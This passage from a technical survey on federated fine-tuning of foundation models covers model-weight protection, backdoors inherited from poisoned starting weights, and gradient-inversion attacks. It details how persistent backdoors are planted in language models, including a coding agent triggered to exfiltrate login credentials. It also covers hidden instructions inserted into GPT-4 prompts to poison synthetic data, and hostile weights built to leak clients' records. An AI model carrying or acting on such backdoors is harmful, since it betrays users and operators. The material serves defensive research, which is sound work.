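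The last column of the table raises doubts about how much these methods protect the original model. After training, FedProxy's clients hold a LLaMA2-7B stand-in that scores 64.3 on these tasks, compared with 50.5 for the original full model. On the language-understanding tests alone, the stand-in scored 86.0 and the full model with the clients' layers scored 80.4, so a client who cares about those tasks does not need the original. Similarly, when Xiao and colleagues used the image model EVA, the fine-tuned emulators were within one percentage point of the full model on all six datasets.

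Research on offsite-tuning often measures privacy by this difference in performance. In *GradOT*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025) try to widen the gap between the fine-tuned emulator and the full model while keeping the full model accurate. *ScaleOT* (2024) reports accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning and adds a further compression step that makes the emulator worse. Clients have less reason to keep a weak emulator, but its low score is a poor measure of how many of the original weights it contains.

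The reduced model sent to clients can contain many of the foundation model's original weights. Xiao and colleagues made the OPT-6.7B emulator by dropping layers, so the client received 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. The emulator scored badly because layers were missing, but a client with enough data and computing power might be able to fill the gaps. FedProxy, by Fan and colleagues, sends about 3.5 billion of LLaMA2-7B's 7 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues say that they aim to reduce direct exposure and offer no formal guarantee of secrecy. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from an emulator.

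### Keeping the middle layers on the server

In split learning, the client holds the first and last few layers and the server holds the middle, so there is no need for the stand-in. For every batch of data, the client sends the output of its first layers to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns the result. During training, the two sides also exchange the gradients they need to update their weights. The calculation is the same as in ordinary training, so splitting the model doesn't by itself reduce accuracy.

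*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) compared split learning with offsite-tuning on four tests. OPT-1.3B averaged 39.1 per cent without fine-tuning, 47.6 with offsite-tuning and 49.8 with split learning. The corresponding scores for OPT-6.7B were 44.6, 52.4 and 53.8, though split learning trained only the outer layers of that model.

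Split learning's main drawback is the amount of communication it requires. On OPT-1.3B, it transferred between 13 and 15 gigabytes in three of the tests and 326 in the fourth, while offsite-tuning transferred 3.5 in each. The client also depends on the server whenever it uses the finished model. The server can reconstruct much of the client's text from the signals it receives, so a practical design has to disguise them. Shi and colleagues' version, which trains the first layers to reveal less and rounds the signals before sending them, averaged 49.3 on OPT-1.3B. Jin and colleagues instead use two small networks that stay on the client, one to scramble the outgoing signals and one to unscramble what comes back, and report a modest loss of accuracy.

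Split learning protects $w_{pre}$ better than an emulator does, since the client in the OPT-1.3B test held only four of the 24 original layers. The client can still send any input to the middle layers and record the output. These outputs contain far more detail than a chatbot's replies, so they might make it easier to train a replica.

### Secure hardware on the client's machine

An operator can also send the whole model in encrypted form and let it run only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. This doesn't change the model's accuracy. But ordinary trusted execution environments have too little memory and are too slow for a large language model, as Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026).

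Many designs therefore give the heavy multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, which the machine's owner can inspect. The secure part first disguises each weight matrix, for example by shuffling and rescaling its columns or adding a simple pattern, and later removes the effect from the result. Adding a random matrix would hide the weights well, but removing its effect would take as much computation as the original multiplication. The disguise has to be simpler than that, which makes it easier to break.

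Like FedBaF, many of these designs rely on fresh randomness to protect weights that stay the same. The secure part changes the disguise every few rounds, but each change gives the attacker another view of the same matrix. Zhou and colleagues developed an attack that lines up the columns across views and uses four of them to remove the added pattern. The attack then restores the original order of the columns with help from a public model related to the secret one, and corrects the remaining errors with a little task data. It produced accurate copies of models protected by earlier designs.

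That attack assumes the owner made the secret model by fine-tuning a public one. A foundation model with no public relative would be harder to copy this way, although the attack's first two stages don't use the public model. Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger disguises, which on average reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy to what querying alone could achieve. They tested these only against their existing attack, not one redesigned to defeat them, so they don't claim the new disguises are secure in general.

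The study covers running a finished model. Federated training would also have to hide the gradients and the updated weights. The study leaves out graphics processors with built-in protection, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which could make a disguise unnecessary. An operator relying on them would need every client to have suitable hardware, and the clinics may not have it.

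## Backdoors inherited from poisoned starting weights

Methods that hide the foundation model from clients also stop them from checking it. A clinic that receives $w_{pre}$ can at least run tests on it, but a clinic in FedBaF has to trust whatever the server blends in. If the foundation model contains a backdoor, both weight initialisation and an anchor will pass it on.

### From one supplier to every client

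Suppose someone publishes a skin-image model that classifies any lesion as benign when a blue sticker lies beside it. The clinics' server downloads the model, finds that it works well on ordinary photographs and sets $w_0 = w_{pre}$. Every clinic in the first round then receives the backdoor. The clinics train on clean records and send back honest updates. A clinic that joins in round 50, or that only uses the finished model, gets whatever remains of the backdoor by then.

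Planting a lasting backdoor is harder for a malicious client than for a supplier of starting weights. Liu and colleagues point out that the client has to wait until the server picks it, and that later honest updates dilute what it planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker with fewer than 1 per cent of the participants could stop the shared model from unlearning a backdoor, but only by continuing to take part. A supplier needs to poison the weights only once, and many federations can use the same model.

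A poisoned foundation model reaches the global model slightly less directly when the server uses it as an anchor, but it already makes up half to two-thirds of FedBaF's first blend. Only the layers that the server leaves out of the blend are safe from the foundation model's supplier.

Replacing the final layer doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. If the supplier doesn't know which labels the clinics will use, it can't tie the trigger directly to "benign", but it can make the earlier layers produce the same features for every picture containing the trigger. The new final layer will then tend to give all of those pictures the same label. Luo, Sun and colleagues take this approach in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, which attacks models that analyse networks, such as citations between papers. Their attacker prepares triggers for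 several sets of features, then uses a few queries to find which trigger produces the label it wants.

### What clean training does to a backdoor

Whether honest training removes a backdoor depends on how the two use the same weights. Let $L_b$ be a loss that is low when the backdoor works and $L_c$ the loss on the clients' clean data. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

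$$-\eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

Kurita, Michel and Neubig used this expression in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) to explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the backdoor's loss rises and clean training erases it. If they point in similar directions, clean training makes the backdoor stronger. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

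Rare triggers come close to the last case. A language model stores a separate list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and training barely changes the list for a word that rarely appears. A supplier who picks an obscure word as the trigger can therefore expect the clients' training to leave its list nearly unchanged. The separation is less clean for images because the same filters process every picture, with or without a trigger such as a sticker.

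Luo and colleagues measured how far each weight moved when they fine-tuned a pre-trained graph network. Most weights hardly changed and a few changed a lot. Their attack searches for triggers that depend on the stable weights, finding inputs to which a clean model already responds as the attacker wants. The attack does not alter the model, so an operator could download exactly the weights that an honest supplier published and still be exposed.

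Ordinary weight decay shrinks even weights that the training data don't use, but usually too slowly to matter. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by about 5 per cent. A penalty toward $w_{pre}$, such as L2-SP, removes even this small effect on the shared layers, because it pulls their weights toward the poisoned values instead of toward zero.

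Robust aggregation doesn't help in any of these cases, because clean training affects the backdoor in much the same way at every client.

### Poison that travels through synthetic data

The main experiments on this problem in federated learning come from three studies by Xi Li, Chen Wu, Jiaqi Wang and others. In all three, the attacker tampers with a foundation model that the server uses to generate training data, not with $w_{pre}$ itself.

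The server asks GPT-4 for labelled text, or for descriptions that the image generator Dall-E turns into pictures. The attacker has inserted hidden instructions into GPT-4's prompt, so some of the examples contain a trigger and have the wrong label. The server trains a much smaller network on these examples, DistilBERT for text or ResNet-18 for images, and sends its poisoned weights to the clients as their starting point. GPT-4's own weights never change and are never sent to the clients.

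This route requires access to the server's queries, whereas direct tampering only requires someone to download a file. It also leaves more evidence, because the server could in principle notice the wrongly labelled examples, while someone who downloads poisoned weights has none to inspect. In the main experiments the server generated 10,000 examples per dataset, and a fifth of those outside the target class carried the trigger. For a balanced ten-class dataset, that is about 1,800 wrongly labelled examples.

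The studies differ in how often the poisoned data are used. In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, Li and colleagues began with the simplest arrangement, in which the server used the data only to prepare the starting weights and then ran plain FedAvg for 50 rounds.

In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2023) gave the clients networks with different architectures, whose weights the server cannot average. Each client trained on the synthetic data, which included the poisoned examples, and then on its own data. In every round, the clients compared their predictions on the synthetic data and adjusted their models toward the group's average prediction, which exposed the models to the poisoned examples again.

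In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, Li and colleagues used the synthetic data to produce the starting weights and again in every later round. After averaging, the server trained the shared model to imitate the clients' predictions on the synthetic examples, a step called distillation. The table gives percentages for non-IID clients.

| Use of the poisoned data | Dataset and number of clients | Clean accuracy: no attack / poisoned data | Attack success: no attack / malicious client / poisoned data |
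|---|---|---|---|
| Start only | SST-2 film reviews, 100 | 86.8 / 86.7 | 11.0 / 63.7 / 99.5 |
| Start only | AG-News topics, 100 | 89.9 / 89.9 | 2.3 / 7.2 / 96.1 |
| Start only | CIFAR-10, 100 | 56.1 / 51.7 | 0.6 / 10.8 / 78.6 |
| Different architectures, every round | AG-News topics, 50 | 89.7 / 87.0 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 72.2 |
| Different architectures, every round | AG-News topics, 5 | 90.7 / 91.7 | 2.1 / 41.9 / 19.8 |
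| Different architectures, every round | CIFAR-10, 50 | 48.2 / 43.0 | 7.5 / 7.4 / 83.8 |
| Start and every round | CIFAR-10, 100 | 89.0 / 88.1 | 7.6 / 8.1 / 93.5 |
| Start and every round | CIFAR-100, 20 | 61.8 / 60.3 | 0.5 / 2.7 / 81.6 |

The accuracies in the last two rows are not comparable with the others, because Li and colleagues tested each client's model on data distributed like that client's own.

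Poisoned synthetic data worked much better than a malicious client in the larger federations, where the server picked only some of the clients each round. This is to be expected, since a malicious client that isn't picked has no effect in that round. The advantage disappeared in some smaller federations. With ten clients that all took part in every round, a malicious client reached 98.5 per cent on AG-News and poisoned synthetic data reached 99.0. With five clients and different architectures, the malicious client did better, at 41.9 per cent against 19.8.

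The comparison also favors the new attack. The malicious client in the start-only study did not scale up its update, and the one in the latest study multiplied its update by only three. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker multiplied its update by 100 and could succeed in one round. The experiments show that a poisoned start is effective, but not that it beats the best attack a client could make.

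When ten clients trained on film reviews with IID data, even the unattacked model gave the attacker's chosen label to 42.1 per cent of the triggered reviews, which can easily happen by accident when there are only two labels. Poisoning raised this to 99.8 per cent, a large increase, but smaller than the 99.8 per cent figure suggests by itself.

Clean accuracy usually changed little on text, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 4 to 5 points in the non-IID runs of the two 2023 studies. In the latest study, the largest fall was below 3 points. An operator might notice a loss of 4 to 5 points if it had an unpoisoned model for comparison, but it normally won't have one.

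### Seven defences against a backdoor that no client planted

The two 2023 studies argue that existing defences would fail but do not test any. The later study by Li and colleagues tested seven. This table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, all active in every round. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the loss in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Defence | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
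|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 / – | 92.1 / – |
| Norm clipping | 72.4 / 3.1 | 71.1 / 0.7 |
| Clipping with added noise | 80.2 / 15.3 | 69.3 / 18.5 |
| Krum | 93.4 / 1.7 | 83.7 / 44.4 |
| ClipCluster | 92.8 / 0.5 | 89.4 / 0.3 |
| SignGuard | 92.8 / 0.2 | 89.8 / 0.2 |
| RFOUT | 92.8 / 0.0 | 90.4 / 0.3 |
| Pruning after training | 84.8 / 0.6 | 63.0 / 0.7 |

ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT, which look for unusual updates, made almost no difference because there were none to find. Krum, which keeps a single client's model, was just as ineffective on IID data. On non-IID data, it reduced attack success by 8 points but lowered accuracy by 44 points.

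Norm clipping lowered attack success by about 21 points, which is surprising because limiting the clients' updates should keep the model closer to its poisoned start. With 100 clients and IID data, however, attack success barely fell, from 96.4 to 95.5 per cent. The server in this system also trains on poisoned data after each aggregation, so it is hard to tell which part of the process clipping affected. The test is worth repeating with a poisoned start and no later poisoning.

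Pruning acts on the model instead of the updates. After training, the clients run clean data through the network, and the server removes units that seem to do little except support the backdoor. Pruning was usually the most effective defence, but attack success in the image experiments stayed above 60 per cent. On AG-News with IID clients, attack success fell further, from 76.1 to 37.8 per cent.

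### Tampering with the weights directly

A supplier who publishes poisoned weights cannot control how users fine-tune them. Kurita and colleagues simulated this with BERT, a language model then commonly used as a starting point for text classifiers. They planted backdoors, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data for three passes, as an ordinary user would.

On film reviews, the poisoned models nearly always gave the attacker's label when a trigger word appeared, while a clean model did so for 4.2 per cent of triggered reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.9 per cent for the clean model and 93.1 per cent for one of the poisoned ones. In most tests, the attacker could use a similar public dataset instead of the user's data. However, when the attacker used a film-review dataset from another source, the simplest method's success rate fell to 14.5 per cent, while a method that avoided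 conflicts with fine-tuning reached 99.8 per cent.

This result came from pooled fine-tuning of a fairly small model, but federated averaging would not obviously change it. Client drift could strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

Recent work with larger models finds that ordinary backdoors fade but seldom disappear completely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that common methods lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while the paper's own backdoor, designed to last, kept more than 99 per cent. In one test, clean fine-tuning on the targeted task reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent but left the durable one at 100.

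Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that fix software by reading files and running commands. Their backdoor made the model try to send secret login details to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The user then trained the model on clean worked examples for 3,000 updates, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Before this training, an ordinary backdoor succeeded every time.

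| Model | Ordinary backdoor: after worked examples / after reinforcement learning | Backdoor built to last: after worked examples / after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 8 / 7 | 21 / 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 20 / 20 | 74 / 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 7 / 8 | 37 / 36 |

The worked examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. In a variant where the comment appeared as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so the increase could be chance. More clean training on the original examples further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it.

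Zhan and colleagues also compared the backdoor's gradient with that of clean training. At all three model sizes, the two gradients initially conflicted for ordinary backdoors and were slightly compatible for durable ones. This fits the formula above only roughly, because even the durable backdoors weakened. The formula describes one step, and the gradients change during training.

Some of these backdoors were poorly hidden. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of a set of 300 software tasks, but only 6.7 per cent after Zhan and colleagues inserted the ordinary backdoor, and the later training did not restore its ability. Anyone who compared the downloaded model's performance with published scores would have been suspicious. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a subtler backdoor triggered by the length of the input. After fine-tuning on an unrelated news task, the backdoor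 still worked about 40 per cent of the time, and the model classified news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that started clean.

Fine-tuning can also change a backdoor without removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on a second, known backdoor. This erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. This differs from ordinary clean training, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't apply to the clinics, but it does show that a trigger can remain active after the attacker's intended response has gone.

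### An honest supplier can deliver poisoned weights

Someone other than the supplier could plant a backdoor, because foundation models train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Researchers have disagreed about how much text an attacker would need.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the training data. It argued that this was practical because tampering with Wikipedia alone might affect up to 0.27 per cent of one widely used dataset. But 0.1 per cent of a large model's training data is a great deal of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore held the number of poisoned documents constant while scaling up the model and its training data.

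The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, roughly 600 times less than the earlier assumption of 0.1 per cent.

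A supplier could easily miss 250 documents among billions of words. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which a trigger switched a model's output from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through training. An operator that starts from a finished assistant may therefore inherit a weaker backdoor than these results suggest.

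### What an anchor does to an inherited backdoor

An anchor limits malicious clients by pulling every change back toward $w_{pre}$. If $w_{pre}$ is poisoned, the anchor also limits honest clients' changes that would repair it.

A toy model gives an idea of the size of the effect. It is not from any of the studies. Let $b_t$ be the share of the backdoor left in the shared model's weights after $t$ rounds, with 1 for the poisoned $w_{pre}$ and 0 for a clean model. Suppose honest training removes 2 per cent of whatever remains in each round, and the server then blends $w_{pre}$ back in with strength $a_t$:

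$$b_{t+1} = \frac{0.98\,b_t + a_t}{1 + a_t}$$

With plain initialisation there is no blending, so $b_{100} = 0.98^{100} = 0.13$. Honest training has removed 87 per cent of the backdoor.

With a constant anchor of 0.1, the share settles at $0.1/(0.02+0.1) = 0.83$, where erosion and blending balance. In each round the clients lower it to about 0.82 and the server raises it back to 0.83, so more rounds do not reduce it further.

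The anchor would look mild to the operator. For a useful weight on which clients close half of the gap to $w^*$ each round, the same strength leaves only a sixth of the gap, but it leaves five sixths of the backdoor because clients remove the backdoor so slowly. An anchor most strongly preserves whatever the clients' data rarely affect, including a good backdoor. For less than 5 per cent of the backdoor to remain, a constant anchor's strength would have to be below about 0.001, which would hardly affect training.

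Gradually weakening the anchor helps remove the backdoor, but slowly. If the anchor's strength starts at 0.1 and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, it is 0.01 by the hundredth round, and 40 per cent of the backdoor remains.

FedBaF starts from random weights, so its initial model contains no backdoor. But its first anchor strength is much higher, between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5 and the clients' changes also shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, reaching a tenth of their first-round size in the hundredth round, the strength is $1.5/(t+1)$. The first blend then gives the model 60 per cent of the backdoor, and by the eighth round it has 90 per cent.

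| Arrangement | Backdoor left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain initialisation | 82% | 13% | almost none |
| Constant anchor of 0.1 | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Anchor of 0.1, fading as $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ | 85% | 40% | 14% |
| FedBaF's rule, random start | 90% | 51% | 7% |

In this example, about four times as much of the backdoor remains after 100 rounds with FedBaF as with plain initialisation. It takes 114 rounds for less than 10 per cent of the backdoor to remain with plain initialisation, and roughly 700 with FedBaF. If malicious clients cooperated with the supplier and kept the changes as large as in the first round, FedBaF's anchor would fade more slowly and almost 90 per cent of the backdoor would remain after 100 rounds.

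An anchor does the most harm when clients' training erodes the backdoor at a moderate rate. If clients' data never affect the backdoor, plain initialisation already keeps all of it, so an anchor can't make it worse. If clients erase it quickly, a fading anchor delays them only briefly.

The share of a backdoor that remains in the weights also differs from its attack success rate. A network might respond to the trigger until most of the backdoor is gone, or stop responding after a small change. A backdoor made for $w_{pre}$ might fail when the server mixes those weights with ones trained from a random start. But FedBaF's blend preserves much of the foundation model's ordinary ability, and it is hard to see why a backdoor should be consistently more fragile than that ability.

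### The nearest thing to a test

No published experiment seems to have trained clean clients from a poisoned $w_{pre}$ with and without an anchor and compared attack success round by round. Park and colleagues' attack experiments used malicious clients, not a poisoned foundation model.

The closest comparison is in the latest study by Li and colleagues, which used ten clients with IID CIFAR-10 data and varied when poisoned synthetic examples were introduced. When the examples affected only the starting weights, attack success began high and fell to about 10 per cent over training. When the server also used them for distillation in every round, attack success stayed above 80 per cent. With clean starting weights and poisoned distillation, attack success took 40 rounds to reach 80 per cent.

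This matches the effect of repeated exposure in the toy model. If attack success fell at a steady rate from 94 to 10 per cent over the 50 rounds, clean training removed about 4.4 per cent of what remained each round. At that rate, a constant anchor of 0.1 would hold an inherited backdoor at about 69 per cent.

Distillation on poisoned examples trains the model to respond to the trigger, whereas an anchor only moves the weights toward values that once produced that response. Distillation may well be the stronger of the two. In the runs where only the starting weights were poisoned, the server also kept distilling with clean synthetic data in each round, which plain FedAvg does not do. The decline to 10 per cent in those runs may therefore overstate how quickly the clients' own training removes a backdoor.

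Cui and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from outside federated learning. They tested fine-tuning methods that stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, such as freezing some of the weights or mixing in old training data, and concluded that these methods make backdoors more persistent. L2-SP may do the same, because it also reduces forgetting, as shown by the ImageNet accuracy it preserved. It has no obvious way to protect what the foundation model learned without also protecting the backdoor.

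In the extreme case, clients freeze the foundation model and train only an add-on, which leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. The add-on can learn to counteract them, but training on clean data provides little signal for doing so.

### Whether long training is enough

One reasonable objection is that clients will erase the backdoor if they fine-tune the whole model for long enough, and several of these results support it. Clean training removed at least four fifths of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors, and nearly all of the effect in Li and colleagues' runs where only the starting weights were poisoned. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a dishonest server that plants advertisements in a federated question-answering model. A few steps of fine-tuning on a client's own clean data gradually suppressed the backdoor. Its trigger was a topic rather than a rare word, so the client's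 ordinary questions could affect it.

The evidence on plain federated initialisation is less reassuring. In the start-only experiments by Li and colleagues, attack success on text fell only slightly over 50 rounds and stayed above 93 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it was still between 74 and 79 per cent at the end, whereas the later study reached 10 per cent with the same kind of network. The studies differed in the trigger, the number of clients and the extra distillation, any of which could explain the gap. An operator therefore can't assume that a backdoor will fade at a particular rate.

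Li and colleagues note that pre-trained weights also give the backdoor less time to erode, because a good start lets the clients finish in fewer rounds. In the toy model with plain initialisation, about 2 per cent of the backdoor remains after 200 rounds, but 36 per cent remains after 50. An operator who stops when accuracy levels off saves communication but keeps more of the backdoor, and one-round fine-tuning would keep nearly all of it.

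An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive long training. Cui et al. and Zhan et al. both made backdoors much more durable without access to the user's later training data. Reinforcement learning, which increasingly follows ordinary fine-tuning, did little to remove the backdoors that remained.

If the clients will run the extra rounds, the operator could try to remove the backdoor by training past the point where accuracy stops improving, but it would not know when to stop. Measuring attack success requires the trigger, which the operator does not have, and accuracy on the clean test set is much the same whether or not the backdoor remains.

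## Starting weights built to reveal clients' data

Hostile starting weights can make clients' updates or the finished model disclose the records the clients trained on. This harms the clients, whereas a backdoor harms the people who use the finished model. In federated learning, clients keep their records to themselves, but they compute every update from those records, so disclosure is still possible.

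### Why an update contains its input

Recovering training records from gradients is called gradient inversion, and in the simplest case it takes only a division. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, explain it with a single layer. Take one unit of that layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a number $b$, the bias. If $g$ is the rate at which the client's loss $F_k$ changes with the unit's output, then

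$$\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial b} = g$$

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives $x$, the client's record. Suppose a photograph has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and $g = 0.3$. The weight gradients are then 0.06, 0.24 and 0.15, the bias gradient is 0.3, and dividing gives the three brightness values. A client that takes one training step and sends the change in its weights reveals just as much, because the learning rate cancels out in the division.

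When a batch has several records, the division gives only a weighted average of them. But many networks replace a unit's negative outputs with zero, and a record whose output is zero adds nothing to that unit's gradient. If only one record in a batch of 100 activates a unit, the division gives an exact copy of that record.

This happens by accident even in models that nobody has tampered with. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) tested networks with ordinary random weights and 1,000 such units in the first layer. From the gradient of a batch of 100 examples, they perfectly recovered about 22 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 25 per cent of film reviews.

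Most image networks don't begin with a layer of this kind, so an honest but curious server usually has to search for images whose gradients would match the ones it received. Fowl and colleagues note that a leading attack of this type recovered only 28 per cent of the images in a batch of 48. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes such reconstruction as improbable in modern image systems. Attacks on models that someone has altered have produced more serious results.

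### A dishonest server

The server can alter the model so that more records activate a unit that no other record in the batch activates. Fowl and colleagues added a small extra layer to a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. Boenisch and colleagues changed only the weights, which is harder to notice. From batches of 100, they recovered 45.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 65.4 per cent of film reviews, roughly double what they recovered with unaltered weights.

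In both attacks the server is the only dishonest party, and it doesn't need poisoned starting weights. It sends out a model every round, so it can start from a clean foundation model and alter the weights later. It can also send altered weights to one client in one round and train normally with the rest. Starting from a carefully chosen foundation model therefore doesn't protect clients from the server's operator.

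Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that attacks in which the server alters the model can recover data more accurately than passive ones but are typically easier for clients to detect.

### A hostile frozen model

Clients that train only an add-on to a frozen model send back far fewer numbers. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) explains that older search-based attacks can't reconstruct inputs accurately in this setting because they need rich gradients. This protection largely disappears when the frozen model is built to reveal clients' data.

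*Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. The frozen model was a Vision Transformer, altered so that each image reached the adapters undistorted. From one client's update on 32 CIFAR-100 images, the attack recovered 110 of the images' 128 patches (85.9 per cent). Smaller adapters leaked less per round, but the server could target different patches each round. With adapters an eighth of the size, it recovered one patch of an example image in a single round and the whole image over five rounds.

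Attacks on LoRA must work differently because its matrices usually have no activation step that switches units off. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) altered both the LoRA matrices and the language models BERT and RoBERTa. With a rank of only 4 and a batch of eight short texts, they recovered 97.8 to 99.8 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the dataset.

These two attacks require someone to provide the hostile frozen model, set the add-on's weights and read the updates that clients send back. A server that supplies its own foundation model can do all three, but an outside supplier would need the server's help. The LoRA attack also isn't designed to keep the model accurate. A client would probably notice this if it tested the model before training, but if it waited to see how training went, it would already have revealed its data.

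### A dishonest supplier acting alone

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) removes the need for the attacker to see any updates. The attacker alters a pre-trained model once, publishes it and later reads the weights of the fine-tuned version. A record captured early in training therefore has to survive thousands of further steps. Feng and Tramèr designed units that change sharply when a record first activates them and then stay inactive, which leaves a copy of the record in the weights.

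The attack recovered dozens of training examples from a Vision Transformer and BERT, including recognisable grey images and nearly perfect sentences. It is somewhat fragile because a unit that fails to switch off can ruin the model, and the published results come from runs where this didn't happen. The hidden units also take up space in the network and reduce its accuracy, though a supplier could compensate by starting from a better model.

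Feng and Tramèr studied a single user fine-tuning the whole model, not a federation. In a federation, averaging would not necessarily hide a captured record. If a unit captures a photograph only at clinic A, which has a tenth of the records, averaging shrinks the changes to the unit's weights and bias to a tenth of their size, but dividing the weight changes by the bias change still gives the photograph. However, changes that small might not keep the unit switched off, and later records could then blur the copy. If the same unit captured records at several clinics, averaging would also mix them together.

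An anchor would add to this uncertainty because it pulls the unit back toward its original state and could reactivate it. FedBaF's early blends with random weights might break the attack altogether, because the attack relies on precise settings in many layers.

The supplier also needs the finished weights, which it can get by joining as a client or by downloading the model if the operator publishes it. If it can only query the model, it can still test whether a particular record was in the training data. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024) made this test much more reliable by altering how well the pre-trained model predicts certain target records. Fine-tuning then leaves a larger difference in how well the model predicts targets that were in the training data and targets that were not.

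The table shows the percentage of training records that the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others.

| Model and private records | Clean pre-trained model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, personal details | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| GPT-Neo with LoRA, personal details | 2.0 | 32.6 |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4 | 93.3 |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 18.8 | 50.3 |

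The ClinicalBERT result is the most worrying for the clinics, because confirming that a record was in the data also confirms the patient's diagnosis. The supplier has to know the candidate records in advance, but the altered GPT-Neo also leaked more about similar records that Wen and colleagues had not targeted, and the test identified about 66 per cent of them.

The GPT-Neo figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary record, because each private item appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. But the attack was hard to notice. After fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy was 74.8 per cent with the altered model and 75.0 per cent with the clean one.

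### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, but if only one record among all the clients activates a unit, that record appears in the sum as clearly as it would in a single update. Fowl and colleagues recovered one photograph from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs. They conclude that secure aggregation then hides only whose record it is. A photograph may reveal that anyway, and the one they recovered showed a minibus with a legible number plate.

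A server can also get around the protocol by sending different models to different clients. In the *MineGrad* experiments, the server sent malicious LoRA matrices to two target clients and matrices of zeros to the others. The other clients' relevant gradients were then also zero, so the sum contained only the targets' data. With either 25 or 100 clients, the attack recovered every token of the targets' 16-token texts and about 80 per cent of the tokens in 32-token texts. To prevent this, clients would need a way to confirm that they had all received the same model.

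Secure aggregation does not protect clients' data from a supplier who extracts it from the finished model, and it also rules out using the median to defend against malicious clients.

### Larger batches and fewer rounds

In a larger batch, a record is less likely to be the only one that activates a unit. The table shows how the share of data recovered falls as batch size grows, and how many whole records that share represents.

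| Attack and data | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Boenisch and colleagues, film reviews | 100% of 20, or 20 records | 25.5% of 200, or 51 records |
| Boenisch and colleagues, ImageNet | 59.5% of 20, or 12 | 28.8% of 200, or 58 |
| Adapters, ImageNet | 90% of 8, or 7 | 62.6% of 64, or 40 |
| LoRA, questions from Yahoo Answers | 99.7% of 8, or 8 | 45.9% of 64, or 29 |

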